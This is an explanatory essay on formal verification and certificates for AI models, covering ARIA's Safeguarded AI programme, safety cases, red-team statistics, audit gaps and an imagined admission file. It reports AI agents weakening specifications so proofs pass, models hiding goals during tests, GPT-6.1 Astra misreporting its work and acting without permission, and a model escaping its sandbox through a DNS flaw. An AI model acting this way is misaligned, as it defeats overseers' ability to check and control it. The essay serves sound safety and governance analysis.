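Other projects suggest that the Signal result wasn't a fluke. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of verified code. At \$3 a line, verifying a 10,000-line library would cost \$30,000. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for two cryptographic algorithms that test versions of Windows already use.

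Success is less certain when nobody knows whether a proof exists. *Formal verification, explained*, from deeptechstars, reports that in May 2026 DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. OpenAI's mathematical results in October suggest that the best systems have improved a good deal since then. But when such a system fails, we often can't tell whether the statement is false, has no short proof, or was too hard for that system.

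### The hard part is now the specification

Chaudhuri and colleagues found specifications harder than code and proofs, the opposite of what Tegmark and Omohundro expected. They spent most of their effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples shows why. They thought it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But someone has to decide whether credentials are still valid when a thief has stolen them or an attacker has reset the password through the owner's e-mail account, and a proof could be correct under either answer.

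An AI that writes both the specification and the proof could also weaken the specification to make the proof easier. For example, an agent that can't prove a function handles every file safely could add the condition that the file must be well formed. The proof might then succeed, but it wouldn't cover the malformed files that attackers send. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) therefore lets agents propose changes to a specification but requires people to approve each one before the agents use it.

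That project concerns liblzma, a compression library. In 2024, an attacker distributed a backdoor through the library's release files. The attacker tampered with the release and build process rather than exploiting a memory error, so a proof of memory safety would not have prevented the attack.

Some qualities may never get a formal specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a secure messaging program that AI agents helped to build, much of it with machine-checked proofs. The paper says that no proof obligation expresses whether the program's interface is smooth or looks acceptable. People can judge that by using the program for a few minutes, but judging whether a chatbot manipulates its users takes longer.

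### Why this hasn't carried over to weights

Signal's designers knew why the ratchet should work, so the agents had good grounds to expect a proof, although they had to follow the designers' reasoning through an enormous amount of detail. A network's weights come from training, and nobody puts such reasoning into them.

Finding the largest number in a list shows how proofs about ordinary programs and trained models differ. A programmer can write a loop that reads the numbers one by one and keeps the largest so far. After each step, the stored number is in the list and no number read so far is larger. This invariant proves the program correct for lists of any length. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained for this task made occasional mistakes. If a model gets even one list wrong, no AI can prove that it is always right, because that claim is false. A programmer can usually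 fix a mistake by correcting the line responsible, but retraining a network to fix one may change many other answers too.

A true claim about a network may also have no short proof. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so without a shortcut, a prover that runs a million times faster could handle only about 20 more undecided ReLUs. An AI might find shortcuts that people have missed, but the leftover errors that Gross and colleagues describe may rule out such shortcuts in deep networks.

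AI has also helped write network verifiers, such as Vibecheck. A better verifier finds proofs faster, but the number of cases it must check still doubles in the same way.

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated that language models would be too messy to verify easily. They proposed using neural networks for discovery and then deploying ordinary code instead, which an AI would write directly or extract from a network through interpretability. This plan is sensible wherever a short program can do the job. For example, a simple dosing rule could replace the vancomycin network and satisfy the same theorem.

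It is much less clear that a program can replace a learned translator or chatbot. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that learned systems outperform anything people know how to code for such tasks. If the extracted program still contained billions of unexplained numbers, a prover would face the same difficulty as with the original network. So far, compact proofs have avoided this difficulty only for very small networks.

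### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put related ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, was lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework. In early 2024, the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

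In November 2025, Dalrymple stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. ARIA moved £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

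The programme published its revised thesis in May 2026 under a new director, Nora Ammann. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme also changed because timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids and water systems once sent signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI could help more attackers reach them.

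ARIA's first reason supports Tegmark and Omohundro's optimism about AI's abilities, and its second casts doubt on their hope for global standards. Neither reason rests on a failed attempt to build a gatekeeper for a frontier model. But the new direction changes what a certificate would cover. A verified firewall could limit the damage an AI can do even if nobody can prove anything about the AI itself, but verifying the firewall wouldn't show that a particular model is fit to deploy.

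Ammann's thesis still includes neural networks that control physical systems. It warns that explicitly proving such a network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. It suggests instead training an AI to find a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its target and falls at every step.

For a very small example, let $x$ be the distance of a grid's frequency from its target, and let a network change it at each step by

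$$f(x)=0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

This equals $-0.5x$ for positive and negative $x$ alike, so each step halves the distance. The function $V(x)=x^2$ works as a certificate because

$$V(x+f(x))=\tfrac14 V(x)$$

A checker only has to confirm that $V$ falls in one step from any starting point, and it follows that the frequency approaches its target over any number of steps. A real grid has many interacting variables, which makes a suitable $V$ much harder to find, but AI is well suited to that search. The checker would still have to prove that $V$ falls at every state the grid can reach, which is a claim about the network over a whole region of inputs. AI-written certificates may therefore help with small controllers well before they help with language models.

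Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people find hidden assumptions and to let those affected by a system discuss how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a grid controller has to cut power to part of a city during a shortage. One specification might protect hospitals first and then share the cuts equally, while another might minimise total economic loss. An AI might prove that a controller follows either rule, but the city's residents would still have to choose between them.

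## How are models admitted now, and where could certificates fit?

At the end of 2026, frontier developers decide whether to train or release a model based on test results, written arguments about risk and approval from senior staff. None appears to require a formal proof about the model.

### Evaluations, safety cases and sign-off

An evaluation tests a model's behaviour, for example by sending it a thousand dangerous requests and counting how many it carries out. A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to apply it to the most capable models.

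OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. They recommend that developers review training tasks by hand, track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and run a live monitor that can pause training. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the research lead, the head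 of safety and the chief scientist give the approvals.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also covers deployment. A model moves from research to internal use to external release, and needs a safety review before each move. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring.

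These reviews have changed what OpenAI trains and releases. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited internal use failed in new ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

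Other developers have similar arrangements. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that names the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic has since rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the version in force since February 2026 centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, according to the company's page on the policy. An affirmative case is a written argument, and neither thezvi's outline of OpenAI's guidelines nor The Indian Express's account of them mentions formal proofs about a model.

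### How much a clean test result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test without a single harmful answer should change anyone's mind. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers at rate $p_1$ and an acceptable one at the lower rate $p_0$. If a model answers $n$ independent prompts without doing harm, the odds that it is the unsafe one should be multiplied by

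$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n}$$

AdvBench, a widely used set of dangerous requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result gives $\Lambda=0.073$, so the odds fall about fourteenfold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77 and the odds fall by only about 23%.

How small $\Lambda$ has to be depends on how bad each of the two errors would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs $\Lambda$ to be 0.01 or less. If $p_0$ is half of $p_1$, reaching that threshold takes 915 clean answers when the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

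Kaur then applied the formulas to eight published test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts, assuming harm rates rather than running the tests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand would complete AdvBench without giving one 59% of the time, and the largest suite 12% of the time. A model that gives one once in a hundred would complete AdvBench without giving one only 0.5% of the time. The suites are therefore large enough to detect common kinds of harm but far too small to reliably detect rare ones. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, we can say with 95% confidence that its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%.

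Real suites provide weaker evidence than these figures imply, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. If AdvBench's prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts.

Some of Kaur's numbers depend on debatable choices. Kaur compares the unsafe model with one that is half as harmful, which makes clean results look like weak evidence, though comparing it with a model that never does harm would only improve the 0.77 to 0.59. Kaur also takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit, which is too few to halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. A developer with automated graders could probably run more prompts, but when harms are this rare, a grader that wrongly flags one answer in ten thousand would report far more false harms than real ones.

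Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. If a red team's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the method succeeds against 90% of both, a failure doesn't change those odds. A regulator therefore can't learn much from a success rate alone, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) separately examines when such rates count as measurements. To find out how often a method works on unsafe models, evaluators have to try it on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

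### Hidden goals and the audit gap

If a model with a hidden goal recognises tests and behaves well during them, it gives the same test answers as a model without a hidden goal. The two rates in Kaur's formula are then equal, so $\Lambda$ is 1 however many prompts the evaluators use.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments are nevertheless starting to ask for evidence of this kind of property. They compared 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, and estimated how much access to a model an evaluator would need to check the claims in each. Their scale runs from sending prompts, through documents and partial access to the model's internals, to the full weights and training data, with state inspection at the top. They use the term "audit gap" for the shortfall between the access needed and the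 access independent evaluators get.

Their table marks three entries red, meaning evaluators lack the necessary access at any scale: the EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems, California's SB-53, and SB-1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Sixteen are amber, meaning special access arrangements could partly close the gap. Only Singapore's AI Verify is partly green, because it mostly tests narrow properties such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. The remaining entry, a United Nations resolution, has no colour.

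The colours are closer to informed opinion than to measurement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal texts, and they count four red entries in their discussion, while the table has three. Their argument about hidden goals doesn't depend on the count, though.

They suggest adding evidence from inside the model. A developer would supply a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers), an experiment that disables the components thought to cause a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce all three in a secure enclave. They think that by 2028 a developer's filing under the EU AI Act could include a "machine-readable verifier certificate" from a 72-hour audit. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1%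 of honest ones.

Such a certificate could establish that a probe reached a certain score on certain examples. Someone would still have to judge whether that score means the model has no hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer might train a model to satisfy the probe, and that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

### Learned components in aviation

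DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, lets manufacturers use formal proofs in place of some tests. The main standard depends on engineers tracing each line of code back to a requirement, which nobody can do for learned weights.

Regulators are still developing rules for learned components. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for machine-learning applications that assist people or work alongside them. It also commissioned a two-year project from Airbus Protect, the company Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE to find concrete ways for manufacturers to demonstrate "learning assurance". This is evidence that a learned component meets its requirements. A proof about a small network could be part of that evidence, but the guidance doesn't make one a general requirement for approval.

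SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have had a joint committee working since 2019. Its main product will be a process standard for developing aircraft equipment that uses machine learning and getting it approved, named ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025 through EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Its slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the publication target, but in June 2026 EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives target dates of June 2027 for the standard's supporting information and for a separate study of reinforcement learning.

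Certificates suit this setting better than they suit chatbots, because the inputs are often physical quantities with known limits, as in the collision-avoidance networks. Seth and Sankarapu reply to people who cite aviation as a model for AI that aircraft fail in ways engineers have studied for decades, within limits set by physics, and that frontier AI doesn't yet have comparable limits.

### An admission file for an imagined model

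Suppose a developer who wants to release a language model with 30 billion parameters must submit a file in which every line is labeled "proved", "measured" or "judged". "Proved" means that a checker accepted a certificate. "Measured" means that someone ran tests and calculated a confidence bound. "Judged" means that named people reached a conclusion from incomplete evidence.

| Claim | Label | Assumption behind it |
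|---|---|---|
| Replies come from the weights with the published fingerprint | Proved for 1,000 sampled replies | The provider fixed its replies before the auditor chose the sample, and evaluators tested this same version |
| 2,000 listed laboratory protocols are absent from the training data | Proved for the declared data; judged for the initial training run | The run used the declared data, and no reworded copies slipped in |
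| A small classifier recognises the question "Are you human?" in 900 regions of wordings | Proved | Real users' wordings fall inside those regions |
| The training sandbox had no route to the internet | Proved for the declared network configuration | The configuration lists every service, and the machines followed it |
| The model carries out fewer than 0.1% of dangerous requests | Measured: none of 3,000, at 95% confidence | The requests resemble real ones, the grader recognises harm, and the model behaves the same outside tests |
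| The model has no hidden goals | Judged | The probes and tests would have revealed one |

The identity line is the strongest, but like any spot check, it would almost certainly miss a provider that used different weights for a single customer.

To prove that a protocol is absent, the developer can sort the fingerprints of all its documents, commit to the sorted list, and show that two neighbouring entries fall on either side of where the protocol's fingerprint would be. This rules out only exact copies, since any edit changes the fingerprint. The developer could use a classifier to look for paraphrases, but then the claim depends on the classifier. Linking the declared data to the weights is harder still. Proving the whole initial run would take too much computation at this size, so someone has to judge the developer's records and any spot checks.

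The small classifier decides when to show a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Like the sentence classifiers in the verifier competition, it depends on a larger, unverified model to turn the user's words into numbers.

To test its sandbox, OpenAI currently has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If they fail, a way out may still exist, as Kang and Kim's argument about exploits implies. A proof about the network configuration can cover every route the configuration allows, but it would have to include less obvious routes such as DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. In the 20 September escape, the model got out through a flaw in the DNS configuration, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

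A certificate can also support the refusal line without changing its label. The developer could prove that the committed weights produced the 3,000 answers, so outsiders wouldn't have to trust its tally, though they would still have to trust that it sent the right requests.

For hidden goals, suppose experts put the chance that a model trained like this has one at 5% before any tests. Suppose also that a test catches 95% of such models and wrongly flags 1% of the others, roughly the figures reported for probes on individual responses. If the model passes, the probability becomes

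$$\frac{0.05\times0.05}{0.05\times0.05+0.95\times0.99}\approx0.27\%$$

If the test catches only half of such models, because they have learned to hide the signs, the probability is about 2.6%. Someone who thinks admitting an unsafe model is 999 times as bad as refusing a safe one would admit the model only if the probability were below 0.1%, and so would refuse it at either figure. The four lines with proofs don't lower this probability.

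### The case for requiring the provable lines now

Proofs are most useful between parties that have reasons to doubt each other. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. To compare models, OpenAI suggested perplexity alongside other evaluations. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the $i$-th token of a text with $N$ tokens, its perplexity on that text is

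$$\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower the perplexity. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

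A certificate could remove that doubt, because perplexity is a simple function of the average prediction error, one of the scores that zkLLMPoT is designed to prove. But the proof wouldn't make perplexity a better measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could also prove the score of a weaker model and keep a stronger one secret.

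OpenAI says that it paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Certificates would let rivals check some of each other's claims without seeing weights or data. Governments also have trouble checking each other's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded levels of assurance and suggests that checking an agreement between the United States and China might require the highest level, AAL-4. Its audits below the third level can miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud.

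Auditors could keep the added computation low by having only a sample of requests proved. At FlashProve's reported overhead, proving one request in ten thousand would add less than 1% to the GPU time a provider spends on processing text. That seems a reasonable overhead for evidence that the public is using the model that evaluators tested.

### The case against

A regulator might also demand lines that are harder to prove. A rule that required proof of an entire frontier training run would in practice ban such runs. Even the identity line has less obvious drawbacks, because existing systems either require the provider to serve an integer version of its model or give a weaker guarantee about the ordinary version. A large company can hire cryptographers to deal with this more easily than a small one can.

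False assurance is a more serious objection. A minister who sees four lines marked "proved" may conclude that the model is mostly proved safe, although none of the four gives much evidence of whether it would deceive anyone. GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably have passed all four. OpenAI stopped its release because of measured dishonesty and overreach, and valid certificates might have made that decision harder to defend to colleagues who wanted to release the model. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" when the evidence doesn't support the step from what someone tested to what they assert, and they admit that their proposal could produce a more technical version of the same problem.

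A rule can reduce this danger by making every line a separate condition, so that proofs cannot make up for a failed honesty test. It can also require a stated assumption for each line, much as Kaur wants developers to publish the exact claim their sample size supports.

Keeping the requirements from drawing effort away from other safety work is harder. If regulators require certificates for network configurations and excluded documents, companies will assign people to produce them, and some of those people might otherwise have looked for hidden goals. thezvi has a related worry about OpenAI's guidelines, that listing known risks encourages developers to focus on those risks. Certificates would add to this pressure because a proof is either accepted or rejected, which makes it easy to count as finished work. But the specialists who write proofs about cryptography mostly don't study deception,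 so the loss may be smaller than critics fear.

### Laws that could accept certificates

Existing laws permit such evidence but don't require it. California's SB-53 requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu note that it doesn't require an outside audit before launch. A developer could voluntarily attach certificates to its transparency report. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and document adversarial tests. Proof that a given set of weights produced the reported results would fit in that documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single process meant to cover both laws, so one set of certificates might serve both.

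A certificate would help less with Article 14 of the AI Act, which expects human overseers to be able to interpret a high-risk system's output correctly. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article gives no standard for deciding whether an interpretation is correct, so a checker does not yet have a criterion to apply.

Developers may settle the practical details before legislators do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could start by standardizing how companies compute a model's fingerprint, since an auditor can't compare the model evaluators tested with the one in use if their methods differ.
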